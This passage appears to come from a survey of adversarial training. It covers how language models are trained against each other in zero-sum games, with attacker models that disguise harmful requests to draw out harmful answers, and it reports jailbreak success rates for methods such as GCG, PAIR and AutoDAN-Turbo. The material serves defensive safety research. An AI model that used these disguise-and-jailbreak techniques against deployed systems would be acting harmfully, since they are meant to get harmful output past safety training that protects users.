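The second part of Wu's explanation, which the transformer result does not contradict, is that large rings in real danger are rare, probably occurring in fewer than one normal game in a thousand. A faulty way of counting liberties therefore gives the right answer almost all the time, and training does little to correct it. When such positions began to appear in a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games, its predictions for many of them changed within two months.

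In the nine-round experiment, the victim played nearly a fifth of its games against an opponent that built rings, and it still lost to rings of a slightly different kind. A shortage of examples therefore does not fully explain why the later defences failed. More examples helped mainly against attacks that resembled them.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which both sides share the same errors. If both copies overrate the safety of a ring, its owner does not protect it and the opponent does not try to capture it. The ring survives, and the result seems to confirm the evaluation. *Beyond the Board* also names self-play as a possible cause, along with something in the strategy of Go.

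One of the transformer's games against professionals, a loss to Ryan Li, supports this suspicion. Li chose a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger and gained an early advantage. Early versions of KataGo had played the same opening badly until Wu added positions from it to the training. The transformer had trained without those positions and had the same weakness.

The two explanations are compatible, since self-play determines which positions are scarce. Separating them would require a Go program that learned from a much wider range of opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO or DeepNash's method for this, but they tested neither. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while others try to exploit it, whereas all these attacks depend on a frozen victim.

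## Language models trained against each other in zero-sum games

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models that keep learning while an opponent attacks them, an approach Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go programs. One model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and another learns to answer them safely. Researchers have also used zero-sum games to fit models to human preferences and to improve their reasoning.

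### Text as a Markov game

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) applies Littman's model to text games. A state is the full context of the game, such as the position on the board. An action is a whole reply, not a single word, and it produces the next state. The reward is zero until the game ends, when the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 in a draw. The opponent can be another model or the same model with different instructions.

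A single exchange of prompt and answer is a very short game of this kind. An attacker writes a prompt b, a defender reads it and gives an answer a, a judge scores the pair, and the game ends. If the defender maximises the score r(b, a), Shapley's recursion takes only two steps:

V(b) = max over a of r(b, a)

value of the game = min over b of V(b).

As in chess, neither player needs to randomise. The game is difficult because it has so many states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 pieces, and training can cover almost none of them.

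### Two answers to the same prompt

An early zero-sum formulation trained language models on human preferences rather than against an attacker. The usual way to fit a model to these preferences is to learn a score for each answer, much like a chess rating, and train the model to maximise it. Single scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) instead learn the probability that a random person prefers one answer to another. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each receives as its payoff the probability that people prefer its answer. These payoffs always add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum.

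Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which 30% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, and 35% prefer 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. Overall, answer 2 beats 1 with probability 65%, 1 beats 3 with 67.5%, and 3 beats 2 with 67.5%. A learned score puts answer 1 slightly ahead, so a model trained on it always gives that answer. The equilibrium policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%.

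Nash-MD, an algorithm from Munos and colleagues, trains the model against a blend of its current and initial policies. For policies stored in a table, they prove that the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of a regularised game, so there is no need to store past policies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence for simple self-play with parametrised policies, but it also identifies a possible instability and proposes a modified update to address it.

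### Simple games as training for reasoning

SPIRAL trains one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward is the result of the game.

Winning is easier in some roles than in others, so the method keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, the second averages −0.4, so a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

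The table gives average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
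| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that had already had further training gained 2 points or less. Some of the skills the models learned from the games may therefore be ones that ordinary training also provides. Most of the gain didn't require several games, since training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smallest model to 43.4%.

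Training against a fixed Gemini model improved reasoning less than self-play did, although the learner's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner had found weaknesses in Gemini to exploit, whereas self-play kept providing an equal opponent. They point out that the self-play model won 51% to 52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half. The benchmark scores are better evidence of progress, though they measure reasoning, not how close the model's play is to equilibrium.

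### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to safety with a method called Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025. One model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it, disguising harmful requests and making benign ones look suspicious. The defender answers the rewritten request. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes.

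A separate classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or comply. Both amounts are 1 in the table.

| Prompt | Answer | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
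| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless and compliant | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total reward. A defender that refuses everything could earn 2 each time if every prompt were harmful, but it averages only 1 with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts.

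Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign requests benign. To preserve the model's ability to hold ordinary conversations, the full method also trains it on its own earlier answers.

Attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing the fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play. This is expected, because an attacker needs only one successful tactic if the defender never adapts.

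Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. That figure matches the result for undisguised harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Average improvements on harmful prompts ranged from 33% to 45% across the four models that already had safety training. Disguised prompts remained harder, with attack success on the WildJailbreak test falling from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama and from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5 7B.

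To see how much the learning attacker contributed, they also trained defenders on fixed prompts, with the same conversation examples. For Qwen2.5 14B, attack success on WildJailbreak was 50.5% after training on fixed prompts and 37.2% after self-play. On a set of well-known jailbreak prompts, the rates were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.6% respectively.

### The safety theorem and its premises

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe against every prompt. They assume that an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal always scores 0. The argument has three steps:

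1. A defender that refuses everything earns 0 against any attacker, so the value of the game is at least 0.
2. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium defender guarantees the value against every attacker.
3. One possible attacker always sends the same prompt b, so the defender's expected reward on b is at least 0. This holds for every b, including prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends.

If the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, that answer must be safe, because an unsafe one would score −1.

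The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A defender with exploitability ε may have an expected reward as low as −ε on its worst prompt. If ε is 0.1 and safe answers score 0, the defender could answer that prompt harmfully 10% of the time, and an attacker who found the prompt could keep sending it.

"Safe" means only that the reward model gives a non-negative score, so a harmful answer that it misses counts as safe. Liu and colleagues tested for overfitting by training with one classifier and evaluating with another, and the improvements remained. This does not rule out mistakes that both classifiers share. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi et al., 2026) avoids a learned judge by using problems with checkable answers. One role corrupts part of a solution, and the other must still reach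 the correct answer. Most questions about harm don't have answers that can be checked this way.

The reward used in training matches the theorem's assumptions only if the harm term is larger than the refusal term. If they are equal, as in the table above, a harmful answer to a benign prompt scores 0, so a non-negative score does not guarantee that the answer is safe.

The rewards for format and for keeping the original intent create another gap, because one player's gain from them is not the other's loss. Liu and colleagues propose treating these rewards as limits on the players' policies, so that the remaining game is still zero-sum, and say the proof then applies unchanged. But one of these limits forbids the defender from refusing benign requests, which rules out the defender in step 1 that refuses everything. The proof would instead need a defender that can always tell harmful prompts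 from benign ones, or at least answer the benign ones safely.

### Separate models and a stronger equilibrium

A single model that plays both roles can confuse them. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker based on Llama 3.1 8B refused to write roughly 25% of its attacks, although the Qwen attackers almost never refused. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model for each role. The attacker first learns from worked examples of rewriting, and then the two models take turns training while the other stays frozen. In Go, repeated rounds of this kind had left a weakness.

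MAGIC aims for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A Nash equilibrium requires the defender to give a best response only to the prompts the attacker does send. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt whose best answer is a refusal, which scores 0, and the defender refuses. On another prompt, the defender would give an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 0.6 and a harmful one worth −1 with probability 0.4. The defender's expected reward there is 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium despite the harmful answers.

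A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out, because the defender could do better by always giving the excellent answer. If the defender can safely refuse any prompt, none of its answers can have a negative score. Wen and colleagues therefore guarantee that each answer is safe, not only that the average reward is non-negative. However, MAGIC's defender trains only on prompts its attacker writes, so training does not enforce the stronger condition on other prompts.

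For Qwen2.5 7B, MAGIC reduced attack success on disguised prompts in the WildGuard test from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam. The comparison may favour MAGIC because the classifier that judged the test also provided MAGIC's training reward. A defender trained against a frozen attacker had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than full MAGIC, in which the attacker also learns (12.7% versus 19.8%), but it complied with fewer harmless requests in another test (81.2% versus 94.5%).

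### The case against a strictly zero-sum objective

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that the attacker's task is too easy when its reward is the negative of the defender's. A good defender helps with benign requests and steers harmful ones towards safe information. Gibberish does neither, so a zero-sum attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing it. The defender then gets little practice against deceptive requests.

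Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake a harmful request for a benign one and comply, or mistake a benign request for a harmful one and deflect. Gibberish brings little reward in either case. AdvGame also uses separate models, and its judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them. Paulus and colleagues report that the resulting defender was more helpful and harder to attack.

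Step 2 of the Self-RedTeam proof fails without the zero-sum objective, because an attacker with a different reward may leave harmful prompts unused. MAGIC's theorem still holds because it uses only the defender's reward. The defender answers last, so its best answer to a given prompt does not depend on the attacker's reward. That reward mainly determines which prompts the defender trains on.

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the attacker. In its method, WaltzRL, one model answers and another suggests corrections. The adviser earns a reward when its suggestion improves the answer, so both models can gain. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and refusals of harmless requests on another benchmark fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training the answering model alone lowered these rates to 13.2% and 11.9%, so the adviser accounts for only part of the improvement.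 The tests used fixed sets of prompts, so they do not show how the pair would fare against an attacker that adapts to it.

### Testing the finished defenders

Wen and colleagues ran several automated attacks on trained defenders based on Qwen2.5 7B. Each attack searches for a prompt that works against the specific model it targets. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the table gives the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

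| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Both methods helped against every attack, but the strongest attack still succeeded more than half the time. As judged by GPT-4o, neither defender had the safety that the theorems guarantee at equilibrium. Unlike Littman's challengers, these attacks do not learn a whole new policy, and their success rates are only lower bounds on how vulnerable the defenders are.

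Wen and colleagues also matched attackers against defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training. The attackers improved at first but later struggled to improve further, which the researchers interpret as the game approaching an equilibrium. The attackers may instead have got stuck on weaker attacks, since AutoDAN-Turbo's success shows that stronger ones existed.

Self-RedTeam trained on single exchanges, but a conversation with several turns is a longer Markov game. Liu and colleagues tested three Qwen defenders against X-Teaming, which plans an attack over three turns. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76–88% before training to 62–80% afterwards.
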